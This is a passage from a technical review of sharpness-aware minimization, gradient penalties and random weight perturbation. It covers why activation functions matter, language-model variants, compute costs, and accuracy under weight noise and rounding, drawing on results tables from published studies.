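| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, augmented images | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 |

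The finite-difference methods had a tuning advantage, because Karakida and colleagues searched over both their step size and their penalty coefficient, while double backpropagation has only the coefficient. This advantage is unlikely to explain the forward difference's lead, because the backward difference had it too and usually did little better than double backpropagation. The lead seems to come from using curvature information from uphill of the current weights.

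They also studied a small model that is easier to analyse. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient is the difference of two squared weights. They proved that, for small steps and small penalties, the forward difference favours solutions with few large coefficients, and that a longer uphill step strengthens this effect. A downhill step weakens it. In their experiments only a few inputs mattered, so the effect reduced the test error, until very long steps made training diverge. It might not help when many inputs matter.

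For ResNet-18, the best settings had a penalty coefficient close to the step size, which makes the update the same as SAM's without the division by the gradient's length. A finite-difference penalty that works well may therefore be SAM or something very close to it.

### Why the activation function matters

The strongest evidence that exact penalties and SAM differ in real networks comes from Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*. They split the Hessian into two parts:

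H = Jᵀ H_z J + the sum over outputs k of (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k

Here z_k are the network's outputs, J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_z is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the curvature the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. The second part, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modelling error, measures the curvature of the outputs themselves, with outputs that strongly affect the loss counting more.

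The two-weight network from the first section shows the split. With weights (1, 2), an input of 1 and a target of 1, the output is 2 and the error is 1:

| Part of the Hessian | Curvature for w₁ | Curvature for w₂ | Interaction between w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Nonlinear modelling error | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full Hessian | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With weights (1, 1), the network fits its example exactly, so both the error and the nonlinear modelling error are zero. Many researchers leave out the nonlinear modelling error because it is zero when the network fits exactly. Dauphin and colleagues argue that it matters earlier in training, when the network still makes errors.

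Much of the nonlinear modelling error depends on the second derivative of the activation function. ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where standard software also returns zero. Double backpropagation therefore provides no information about what would happen if a unit switched on or off. The slope of GELU, an alternative activation function, changes gradually, so its second derivative is useful over a range of inputs.

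Dauphin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with GELU and with ReLU, using an exact penalty on ‖g‖₂. Without the penalty, both networks scored 76.8%. As λ increased to 0.1, accuracy rose for the GELU network and fell for the ReLU network. WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 showed the same contrast. The results are averages over five runs.

ReLU and GELU differ in other ways too, so Dauphin and colleagues also tested a family of functions between them. They multiplied the input x by Φ(βx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting β = 1 gives GELU, and increasing β brings the function closer to ReLU by concentrating its second derivative in a tall spike of width about 1/β. Without the penalty, β made no difference to accuracy. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, accuracy fell as β increased, and at large β it was lower than with ReLU. This fits the smoothed-kink example, in which the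 exact penalty is usually zero and occasionally very large.

Their most direct test changed only the second derivative that the software reports, leaving each activation's output and slope the same. The reported second derivative was a smooth bump around zero for "augmented ReLU" and zero everywhere for "diminished GELU". Ordinary training never uses the second derivative, so these changes affect only the penalty. On ImageNet, augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and diminished GELU did about as badly as ReLU. This is good evidence that the missing second derivative causes the penalty's failure with ReLU.

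SAM worked with both activation functions and matched the exact penalty's accuracy on GELU networks. With only two runs per setting, small differences between the methods could be noise, but the gap on ReLU networks at large ρ was significant. The path-averaged Hessian explains the result. SAM computes two ordinary gradients, and if a unit switches on or off between them, the second gradient includes the effect, whatever second derivative the software computes.

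Random weight perturbation also differs from gradient penalties because of the nonlinear modelling error, since it penalises the trace of the full Hessian, which includes that error. Dauphin and colleagues compared it with a penalty on the full trace and a penalty on the Gauss–Newton trace alone. The Gauss–Newton penalty improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points, and the other two methods helped little. For ordinary classification losses, the Gauss–Newton trace equals the average squared gradient norm over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the most accurate of the three methods is a kind of gradient penalty.

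That ranking may not hold for weight robustness. Hardware noise raises the loss according to the full trace, so a penalty that omits part of the trace may not account for all of that increase. The two traces are equal for a model that fits its data exactly, so the choice between them should matter most for models that do not.

### Why Zhao and colleagues' penalty beat SAM

Zhao and colleagues got better accuracy with their gradient penalty than with SAM on architectures that normally use ReLU. The table gives their test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs for CIFAR and three for ImageNet.

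| Network and data | Standard training | SAM | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

This seems to contradict Dauphin and colleagues, but Zhao and colleagues compute their penalty as a finite difference. Like SAM, they take the second gradient some distance away, 0.05 or 0.1 in the settings that worked best, so the penalty also reflects units that switch on or off between the two points. Their experiment compares two mixtures of the same two gradients, SAM's with α = 1 and one with α of about 0.7 or 0.8.

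The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, which had one more setting to tune. For the CIFAR networks, Zhao and colleagues first chose the best r for SAM, then kept that r and tried nine values of α. On CIFAR-100, the penalty improved on SAM by 0.5 points and the standard deviation between runs was under 0.2, so the gain is probably not just luck. On ImageNet, they fixed r at 0.05 and tried only two values of α, and the penalty still did better than SAM.

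Strengthening the penalty to α between 1.1 and 2 did not help. The gradient norm fell rapidly to near zero, and the test error rose as soon as this fall began, which at α = 2 was almost immediately. A small gradient norm, which the penalty is designed to produce, is therefore not enough for good accuracy.

The gain also does not seem to come from finding the worst nearby weights more accurately. Chen and Zhou proved that, for a nearly quadratic loss, some mixture of the two gradients points towards those weights better than SAM's gradient does. For the quadratic loss at (1, 1), that mixture has an α of about 1.5, which is above SAM's value of 1, but Zhao and colleagues got their best accuracy with α below 1.

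All these comparisons, from Karakida and colleagues to Zhao and colleagues, measure accuracy on unseen data, not tolerance of weight changes. The rounding experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues suggest some caution about applying Dauphin and colleagues' result to weight robustness. In those experiments, an exact ℓ1 penalty made networks of types that normally use ReLU more accurate after rounding but had little effect on their accuracy before it. An exact penalty may therefore protect a ReLU network against rounding without improving its ordinary accuracy.

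### The same split in language models

In language models, SAM itself can fail to improve the loss on unseen text. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues trained small transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025). SAM usually did worse than AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, despite needing about twice the computation per step.

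They traced the problem to the same two parts of the Hessian. To first order, SAM adds ρHu to the gradient. This term is the sum of a Gauss–Newton contribution, which they call the logit path after the logits (a model's raw output scores), and a contribution from the nonlinear modelling error, which they call the functional path. In vision transformers, the two contributions were of similar size for most of training. In language models, the logit path made up nearly all of the added gradient after the first few steps. The two paths also tended to point in opposing directions, so following one could undo progress on the other.

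A model can easily reduce its sharpness through the logit path by becoming overconfident, without learning anything useful. Suppose a model chooses between two next words and gives one of them probability p. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, whether or not the favoured word is correct.

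Singh and colleagues' remedy, functional SAM, removes the logit path from the update:

- SAM: J(w + ε)ᵀ × the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs at w + ε
- Functional SAM: J(w + ε)ᵀ × the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs at w

Functional SAM uses the perturbed weights to calculate how the outputs respond to weight changes, but uses the original weights to determine which outputs should rise or fall. It needs about as much computation as SAM.

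Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which rescales each weight's perturbation using statistics that AdamW already collects. If the rescaling exactly undid the Gauss–Newton matrix, the logit path would add only a multiple of the ordinary gradient, and only the functional path would add new information. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* points out a possible drawback of a related method, Fisher SAM. When its rescaling matches the full Hessian of a nearly quadratic loss, the first-order rise in loss is ρ√(2(L − L*)), where L* is the lowest possible loss. This rise is the same for flat and sharp minima, so the perturbation gives no first-order reason to prefer flat ones. AdamW's statistics give only a rough, weight-by-weight estimate of curvature, so neither idealised case applies exactly to Singh and colleagues' method.

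The table shows their losses on held-out text, where lower is better. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size.

| Number of weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned functional SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

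Preconditioned functional SAM was best at every size, but its advantage over AdamW shrank from 0.06 to 0.02. The runs in each row have the same number of steps, so the SAM methods used about twice as much computation as AdamW. AdamW might close a gap of 0.02 with longer training. The two failures were numerical breakdowns. In shorter runs, Singh and colleagues prevented them by increasing the radius gradually, but SAM then only equalled AdamW.

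The activation function made little difference here, as Dauphin and colleagues' explanation predicts for methods that take a real step. In a model with 2 million weights, preconditioned functional SAM lowered the loss by 0.046 with GELU and 0.037 with ReLU. Singh and colleagues did not train language models with an exact gradient penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does not test one either, because it computes its penalty with Karakida and colleagues' forward difference.

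It is also unclear whether removing the logit path is right for every task. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies SAM to the logits themselves when tuning language models on people's preferences between answers. Singh and colleagues allow for such cases with a version that can weight the two paths in any proportion.

Singh and colleagues call SAM's reduction in sharpness spurious because it does not improve the loss on unseen text, but it could still help a model tolerate weight changes. In their model with 118 million weights, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 9.3 with AdamW, 8.9 with preconditioned functional SAM and 3.4 with ordinary SAM, which also had the lowest Hessian trace. Near a minimum, the largest rise in loss that a small weight change could cause would therefore be smallest with ordinary SAM,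 although its loss before the change was the highest. But if the low curvature comes from overconfidence, it may not make the model's choice of words any more stable.

Testing models after changing their weights is more informative. When Singh and colleagues set a growing share of the smallest weights to zero, models trained with sharpness-aware methods tended to degrade more gradually than those trained with AdamW. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* used ordinary SAM, including the logit path. Before any weight change, its smaller models had losses similar to or higher than those of AdamW models. The paper also applied SAM late in the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and the drop in benchmark performance from rounding to 4 bits was 40% smaller than with AdamW. Ordinary SAM can therefore make a language model more robust to rounding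 even when it is a poor way to lower the model's loss.

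## What each method costs to run

Training spends most of its computation on gradients, so the number of gradient computations per minibatch is a good first estimate of how much computation a method needs. SAM needs two where ordinary training needs one, so it roughly doubles the computation. Researchers have found several ways to reduce this, but they usually check only whether the model stays accurate on unseen data. Of the variants below, only those that apply SAM or a penalty late in training have evidence that they also preserve weight robustness.

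### Counting gradient computations

The table gives each method's approximate cost per minibatch, in multiples of one ordinary gradient computation (a forward pass and a backward pass).

| Method | Cost per minibatch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Random weight perturbation | 1 |
| SAM with one uphill step | 2 |
| Finite-difference penalty | 2 |
| Exact penalty by double backpropagation | 3 |
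| Adversarial training with ten attack steps | 11 |
| Adversarial training with ten attack steps and AWP | 12 |

Random weight perturbation adds almost no computation because drawing noise needs no gradient. Each further uphill step in SAM adds one gradient computation per weight update. XSAM, Chen and Zhou's refinement, needs at most about 2.5% more computation than SAM because it searches for a better direction only once per epoch.

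Karakida and colleagues counted the large matrix multiplications that double backpropagation needs in a fully connected network with L layers. An ordinary gradient takes 3L, because each layer needs one to compute its output, one to pass the error signal back and one to compute the gradient for its weights. A finite-difference penalty computes two gradients, so it takes 6L. Double backpropagation computes one gradient and then differentiates through all 3L multiplications. Differentiating each one takes two more, one for each matrix being multiplied, so the total is 9L.

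By this count, a finite-difference penalty should take two-thirds as long as double backpropagation. Karakida and colleagues timed both on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and found that the finite-difference penalty took less than half as long for ResNets.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured these times per epoch for their exact ℓ1 penalty:

| Network and data | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Ratio |
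|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 14 seconds | 79 seconds | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 24 seconds | 209 seconds | 8.7 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 33 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes | 8.6 |

The count predicts a ratio of 3. Part of the difference may come from the activations, which their penalty also covered, and part from the many smaller operations that the count ignores. The experiments ran on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, with the PyTorch of about 2020. Software and hardware have changed since then, so the ratios may be smaller today.

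AWP and SAM each add one gradient computation per minibatch, but the relative increase is much smaller for AWP because adversarial training already computes many gradients. With ten attack steps, it computes about eleven per minibatch, ten to alter the images and one to update the weights. One more adds about 9%, close to the 8% reported in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. SAM is added to a method that computes only one gradient per minibatch, so it doubles the number.

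AWP still takes much more computation than ordinary training. It needs about twelve gradients per minibatch, six times as many as SAM. Someone who wants only weight robustness doesn't need the ten attack steps, and without them AWP is essentially SAM and also takes twice the computation of ordinary training. The more thorough versions that Wu and colleagues tried take far more. For example, alternating three times between images and weights takes about 34 gradients per minibatch.

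### How far measured times can be trusted

SAM can take less than twice as long as ordinary training, because loading data and other fixed work take the same time with either method. Deng and Pang (2025), in *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 and measured the images processed per second. SAM ran at 59% of the speed of ordinary training for ResNet-18 and at 51% for the much larger WideResNet-28-10. Times for small networks therefore understate how much SAM slows the training of large ones.

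Training times also vary for reasons unrelated to the method. In *Temperon*, Mastromichalakis (2026) found that the same optimiser took from 14.3 to 21.9 seconds per epoch, depending on what else the computer was doing. That spread is larger than many of the savings reported below. To avoid this, Mastromichalakis counted the epochs needed to reach a given accuracy and multiplied them by the time per epoch on an idle GPU.

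### Working on fewer weights or layers

Perturbing fewer weights saves time only if the computer can skip work as a result. *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sparse SAM, which sets part of the perturbation to zero, but only after the time-consuming work of computing the full gradient. Mi and colleagues describe the speed-up as potential because it depends on hardware that can skip zeros.

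Perturbing only layers with few weights reduces SAM's computation only modestly. Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, cite evidence that perturbing only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, keeps much of SAM's benefit. But these layers are spread throughout the network, so the first backward pass must still run from end to end. Skipping the other layers' weight gradients in that pass would save only about L of SAM's 6L multiplications, by Karakida and colleagues' method of counting.

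Restricting the method to layers near the output saves more computation, because the extra backward pass can stop early. Lee (2024) applied a finite-difference penalty at each step to the few layers with the largest gradients, which were mostly near the output, in *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning*. The table shows test accuracy in per cent and training speed on two GPUs.

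| Method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Images per second | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.96 | 659 | 79.41 | 229 |
| Penalty on all layers | 92.64 | 460 | 80.83 | 140 |
| Penalty on four layers | 92.81 | 604 | 81.25 | 191 |

Penalising every layer made training 43% slower for ResNet-20 and 64% slower for WideResNet. Penalising only four layers reduced these slowdowns to 9% and 20%, and the difference in accuracy between penalising four layers and all layers was within the variation between runs.

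It is less clear that the penalty on four layers protects against weight changes, because noise and rounding affect every layer, including those the penalty leaves out. Lee found that penalising a few layers lowered the gradient norm of the whole network about as much as penalising every layer. But in both cases the norm rose above its level in ordinary training after the learning rate was cut, so the loss of the finished networks may have been no less steep than without the penalty.

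Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) skip layers in both of SAM's gradient computations during fine-tuning (*Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*). At each step, their method randomly picks a subset of layers, favouring those with large recent gradients, and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested it on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. The table also includes two older variants. RST perturbs the weights at a random half of the steps, and ESAM uses a random half of the weights and a selected half of the examples.

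| Method | DeiT-Small, seconds per epoch | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, seconds per epoch | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 119 | 87.49 | – | 59.04 |
| SAM with AdamW | 231 | 87.86 | 15,969 | 59.29 |
| RST | 180 | 87.75 | 14,317 | 59.29 |
| ESAM | 202 | 87.72 | 14,013 | 59.30 |
| Sparse-layer SAM | 198 | 87.83 | 12,690 | 59.36 |

Sparse-layer SAM took 21% less time than SAM on Llama and 14% less on DeiT. On DeiT, its two backward passes together computed gradients for slightly fewer weights than one AdamW step does, yet each epoch took 67% longer than with AdamW, because the method still needs two full forward passes and must still backpropagate through the unchanged layers. Counting active weights therefore greatly overstates the time saved. The Llama scores all lie within about 0.3 points of each other, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how much they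 vary between runs, so the scores don't show which method is best.

Cheng and colleagues also timed a version of sparse SAM, which took 5% longer per epoch than ordinary SAM on DeiT. This confirms that setting perturbations to zero does not save time by itself.

### Reusing gradients

SAM's update gradient is the ordinary gradient plus an extra term that comes from moving the weights. If the extra term changes slowly, training can compute it occasionally and reuse it in between. LookSAM computes it at fixed intervals. Deng and Pang's method, ARSAM, computes it more often when its size grows relative to the ordinary gradient, which happens mostly late in training. On steps where ARSAM doesn't recompute the term, it adds the most recent value.

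| Method, on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 accuracy | Images per second | WideResNet-28-10 accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.84 | 3,181 | 82.47 | 685 |
| SAM | 81.04 | 1,866 | 84.71 | 351 |
| SAM every fifth step | 80.59 | 2,715 | 83.06 | 549 |
| LookSAM | 80.48 | 2,115 | 83.52 | 552 |
| ARSAM | 80.92 | 2,537 | 84.64 | 470 |

ARSAM was 34 to 36% faster than SAM and kept nearly all of its accuracy. On WideResNet it computed the extra term on 37.5% of steps, so it averaged 1.375 gradients per step, which should have made it 45% faster than SAM. The simpler methods were somewhat faster still but lost most of SAM's accuracy gain on WideResNet.

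Deng and Pang also used ARSAM for quantisation-aware training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with weights and activations at 4 bits. It scored 89.63%, compared with 89.75% for SAM and 88.86% for ordinary training, and was 59% faster than SAM. Because training simulated the same rounding as the test, these results do not show whether the networks would tolerate other weight changes.

Reusing the whole gradient from the previous step to perturb the weights reduces the work to one gradient computation per step. Cheng and colleagues tested this method, called S²-SAM, and found that each epoch on DeiT took only 1% longer than with AdamW. But it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.1 points over AdamW, to 87.59%, while SAM raised it by 0.37 points. On eight language tasks, its gain was about a tenth of SAM's. The previous gradient comes from different examples, so the perturbation is no longer the worst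 one for the current minibatch.

Two recent methods avoid the first backward pass in other ways. *EMASAM* (2026) moves the weights away from their running average, which requires storing the average but no gradient. *ZO-SAM* (2026) estimates one of the two gradients using only loss values from forward passes.

### Applying the method only late in training

Starting with ordinary training and switching to SAM late in the run also saves time. Mastromichalakis trained a wide 110-layer ResNet for 100 epochs, using SAM either throughout or only in the last 57 epochs. On CIFAR-100, both versions finished at 82.3% accuracy, but the late version reached 82% in 35% less time. Spreading at least as many SAM steps evenly over the run gave only 81.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the late version reached 69% in 38% less time than using SAM throughout, and the final accuracies were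 again nearly equal.

Mastromichalakis also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, once with each method:

| Training with the Muon optimiser | Loss on held-out text | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 3.318 | 3,079 |
| SAM throughout | 3.310 | 5,335 |
| SAM for the last 30% of steps | 3.305 | 3,796 |

The two SAM runs differ by less than the measured noise, so late SAM did about as well in 29% less time. *Temperon* also reports that late SAM is ahead by about 0.06 when both methods have run for the same time. That comparison is biased towards late SAM, because by then it had finished lowering its learning rate and the full SAM run had barely started lowering its own.

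The best evidence for improving weight robustness also comes from applying these methods late in training. As the previous section described, using SAM late in OLMo-2-1B's training reduced the harm from 4-bit rounding by 40%. Alizadeh and colleagues improved robustness to rounding with a penalty applied only in the last 15 epochs or during fine-tuning. This makes sense because only the final weights have to tolerate the changes.

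Using an exact penalty for even a short part of training can add many hours. At Alizadeh and colleagues' speeds, 15 epochs on ImageNet take 71 hours with the penalty instead of 8. That would more than double the total for a 90-epoch run, from 50 hours to 113.

### Memory and multiple devices

SAM needs little extra memory in small models. Its two gradient computations run one after the other, so the second can reuse the memory of the first. SAM must store either the perturbation or the original weights so that it can undo the perturbation. For DeiT-Small's 21.7 million weights, that takes about 87 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Cheng and colleagues measured peak memory use of about 8.5 gigabytes both with and without SAM. For a model with 3 billion weights in a 16-bit format, the stored copy would take about 6 gigabytes.

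Sparse-layer SAM reduced peak memory by about 8% for both DeiT and Llama. Double backpropagation, by contrast, needs more memory than ordinary training.

When training runs on several chips, the amount of communication depends on whether they share a perturbation. If each chip computes its own, as in Foret and colleagues' version of SAM, the chips need to exchange only the second gradient. If they use a single perturbation for the whole minibatch, they must exchange both gradients, although this matches hardware faults and rounding better. SAMPa shortens training by computing the two gradients at the same time, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it uses more memory.

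Every example in a minibatch could have its own perturbation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, note that a minibatch of N examples then needs 2N forward and 2N backward passes. Each pass handles just one example, so the total arithmetic is similar to SAM's, but the chip can no longer process the examples together. Their approximation gives more weight to examples whose gradients change quickly. It needs three extra forward passes per minibatch and has an overhead of 18% relative to SAM.

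### The cost of tuning

Published times usually cover one run with settings already chosen. Trying five values of ρ with SAM takes as much compute as ten ordinary runs. Trying a new λ with Alizadeh and colleagues' penalty means repeating the penalised epochs, which takes 71 hours per value at their ImageNet speed.

Standard settings do not always carry over to new tasks. Mastromichalakis fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, on four tasks. Using SAM throughout training with a radius of ρ = 0.05 lowered the average score from 80.5 to 79.5. Smaller radii avoided the drop but did not improve the score. Cheng and colleagues found a gain for RoBERTa with ρ = 0.01, from 86.0 to 86.9 across eight tasks. More than a third of that gain came from one task with only 277 test questions, where the model trained with SAM answered eight more correctly.

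The variants that need less computation than SAM add settings. Lee's method requires choosing a number of layers, and ARSAM requires choosing a number that controls how often it computes the extra term. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, raising the ARSAM setting from 0.1 to 0.4 increased accuracy from 83.07% to 84.67% but slowed training by 22%. Deng and Pang used a different value for each image dataset. If a variant takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training and SAM takes twice as much, one extra trial run of the variant uses three times the computation it saves over SAM in a single run.

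### Large language models and equal computing budgets

The timings for language models cover only models with up to about 3 billion weights, far smaller than the largest current models. Using SAM throughout pre-training would roughly double its already very large cost, while using SAM for only the last 30% of steps would add about 30% more gradient computations.

In reinforcement learning, SAM can add much less overhead. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) trained language models to reason by rewarding correct answers and applied SAM at every fifth or tenth step. Total training time stayed within 0.1 hours of the run without SAM, and memory per GPU was similar or lower. Applying SAM at every fifth step adds at most 20% to the gradient computations, and generating the answers probably takes up much of the remaining time. Applying SAM at every fifth step instead of every tenth made the model more likely to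 succeed at least once in many attempts, but less accurate on a single attempt.

SAM's extra computing time matters most when researchers compare SAM with ordinary training. When Foret and colleagues introduced SAM, they let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs as SAM. Lee, Deng and Pang, and Cheng and colleagues gave every method the same number of epochs, so ordinary training had less computing time. AdamW could have completed 33 epochs on DeiT in the time sparse-layer SAM took for 20, and the longer training might have closed some of the 0.34-point gap in accuracy. Late SAM took 23% longer than ordinary training on GPT-2 and lowered the loss by only 0.013, which longer ordinary training might have matched.

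Ordinary training also reaches modest accuracy targets much sooner. Mastromichalakis's network took 1,567 seconds to reach 80% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, and 4,416 seconds with a method that combined late SAM with Muon. In that setting, SAM is worth the extra time only if the user needs an accuracy that ordinary training cannot reach.

For weight robustness, random weight perturbation is a harder baseline to beat than ordinary training. Both take about the same compute per minibatch, so random weight perturbation can run for twice as many epochs as SAM with the same total compute.

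## Tests under random noise, rounding and hardware faults

Networks trained with SAM are more accurate than those trained with random weight perturbation (RWP) when the noise on the weights is weak, and less accurate when it is strong. Two groups have found this kind of reversal, using different networks and different noise. Neither tested a gradient penalty, and no published study seems to compare all three methods under the same weight changes.

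### SAM and random perturbation under the same noise

Jacobson and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, using ordinary training, SAM with four radii and RWP with six noise levels. They then added Gaussian noise to the trained weights, scaling the noise to the largest weight in each filter, so a noise level of 0.02 means a standard deviation of roughly 2% of that weight. For each setting they trained three networks and drew ten noise samples. The table shows each method's average test accuracy (%) at its best setting.

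| Test noise | Ordinary training | RWP | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.31 | 78.96 | 81.15 |
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

At 0.02, SAM leads RWP by 1.5 points, which is several times the variation between runs. At 0.03, it leads by half a point, but its own runs vary by about a point, so the two methods are level. At 0.07, RWP leads by almost eight points.

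SAM's advantage under weak noise comes mainly from its higher accuracy without noise. Under noise of 0.02, the best SAM network lost about 1.2 points, falling from 80.27% to 79.12%, and the best RWP network lost about 1.0, falling from 78.69% to 77.65%, so by this measure their weight robustness was nearly equal. Jacobson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from plots showing that the SAM networks most accurate under noise were also the most accurate without it. RWP can give up some accuracy without noise to gain robustness, which is worthwhile when the noise is strong.

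For each network, Jacobson and colleagues kept the epoch with the highest accuracy on test images under noise, which favours SAM and ordinary training. With those two methods, this accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell, whereas with strong RWP it rose until the end and levelled off. Training for the full 200 epochs without checking accuracy under noise would therefore probably show a larger advantage for RWP. SAM also used about twice as much computation, since every method ran for the same number of epochs.

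### Why SAM falls behind under strong noise

Increasing SAM's radius did not help against stronger noise. As the test noise increased, RWP's best training noise rose from 0.05 to 0.08, while SAM's best radius stayed at 0.2 or 0.3. With a radius of 0.8, SAM scored 72.34% without noise and 19.02% at a noise level of 0.07, far below ordinary training.

Jacobson and colleagues trace this to small gradients. SAM moves the weights in the steepest direction, so even a short step raises the loss much more than a long random one. The resulting updates quickly push the weights towards flatter regions, where gradients are small. The updates then shrink, and training stalls while the loss is still high. They call this the flatness-induced vanishing gradient.

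Their measurements support this account. The gradients at SAM's perturbed weights were much smaller than those at RWP's, and SAM's weights moved a much shorter total distance during training. The gradients were smallest in the early epochs, when the learning rate is highest and the weights would normally change most.

Another problem with SAM is that accuracy under noise eventually fell late in training with every radius that Jacobson and colleagues tried. They compared the directions of each method's update gradient and the ordinary gradient at the unperturbed weights. By the end of training, the two were almost perpendicular for RWP, while SAM's update kept a substantial part of the ordinary gradient. Further training with SAM therefore kept moving the weights towards the kind of sharp minimum that ordinary training finds, only more slowly, which would explain the fall in accuracy.

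### Training with more noise than the network will face

Jacobson and colleagues got higher accuracy by training with more noise than they tested with. At a weak test noise of 0.02, raising the training noise from 0.02 to 0.05 improved accuracy by a negligible 0.01 percentage points. At a test noise of 0.07, raising the training noise from 0.07 to 0.08 improved accuracy from 59.39% to 61.36%. They did not try constant training noise above 0.08, so the best level may be higher still.

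They explain this by extending the PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM. In the extended bound, the expected loss under noise is at most the noisy training loss plus a term that shrinks as the noise grows. Where the Hessian's trace is positive, as it should be near a minimum, the expected loss rises with the noise, so a bound for the training noise also holds for any weaker test noise. More training noise increases the noisy training loss but reduces the second term, and the sum can be lowest when the training noise exceeds the test noise. As with SAM, the bound is far too loose to predict real accuracies, so the evidence that extra noise helps comes from the experiments.

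A further experiment on Tiny ImageNet shows where the benefit comes from. Jacobson and colleagues measured accuracy under the same noise on both training and test images. These are the results in per cent at a test noise of 0.05:

| Training noise | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 72.87 | 43.65 |
| 0.04 | 82.04 | 48.82 |
| 0.05 | 78.81 | 48.54 |
| 0.06 | 76.95 | 50.68 |
| 0.08 | 68.47 | 54.26 |

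The network trained with the most noise did worst on the training images and best on the test images. Extra noise therefore helps by reducing overfitting, and it may help less when a network has enough data to avoid overfitting. This could be why Joshi and colleagues saw little benefit.

### Increasing the perturbation gradually

If large perturbations do most of their damage early in training, starting with small ones should help. Jacobson and colleagues tested two schedules that increase the perturbation from zero to a maximum and then hold it there. Their quadratic schedule for RWP is

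σₜ² = σₘₐₓ² (t/T)² until step T

The quadratic schedule is named for how its variance grows, so its standard deviation grows linearly. In the linear schedule, the variance grows linearly instead. The table compares the quadratic schedule with a constant perturbation.

| Test noise | RWP, constant | RWP, quadratic | SAM, constant | SAM, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.65 | 78.26 | 79.12 | 79.49 |
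| 0.03 | 76.26 | 77.00 | 76.82 | 77.13 |
| 0.05 | 71.04 | 72.43 | 66.51 | 68.11 |
| 0.07 | 61.36 | 65.27 | 53.61 | 60.24 |

The improvement was largest at 0.07, where RWP gained 3.9 points and SAM gained 6.6. With the schedule, SAM could use a maximum radius of 1.0, which supports the idea that large perturbations mainly cause trouble early in training. SAM did best when the radius reached its maximum about a quarter of the way through training, and RWP did best when the noise reached its maximum a little after halfway. RWP still led by five points under the strongest noise.

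The reversal between SAM and RWP also appeared in three ResNets of other depths and three wide ResNets. In all six, SAM was better at a noise level of 0.02 and RWP was better at 0.07. For ResNet-50, for example, SAM scored 81.29% and RWP 79.81% under the weaker noise, but SAM scored 54.22% and RWP 64.87% under the stronger noise.

The noise level at which RWP overtakes SAM depends on the task. On Tiny ImageNet with constant perturbations, SAM was slightly ahead at a noise level of 0.02, but at 0.03 RWP reached 62.19% accuracy and SAM 50.63%. SAM's accuracy at 0.03 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points between networks trained from different random starts. Gradually increasing SAM's radius to 0.5 raised its accuracy at 0.03 to 58.88%, while RWP with its own schedule reached 63.82%.

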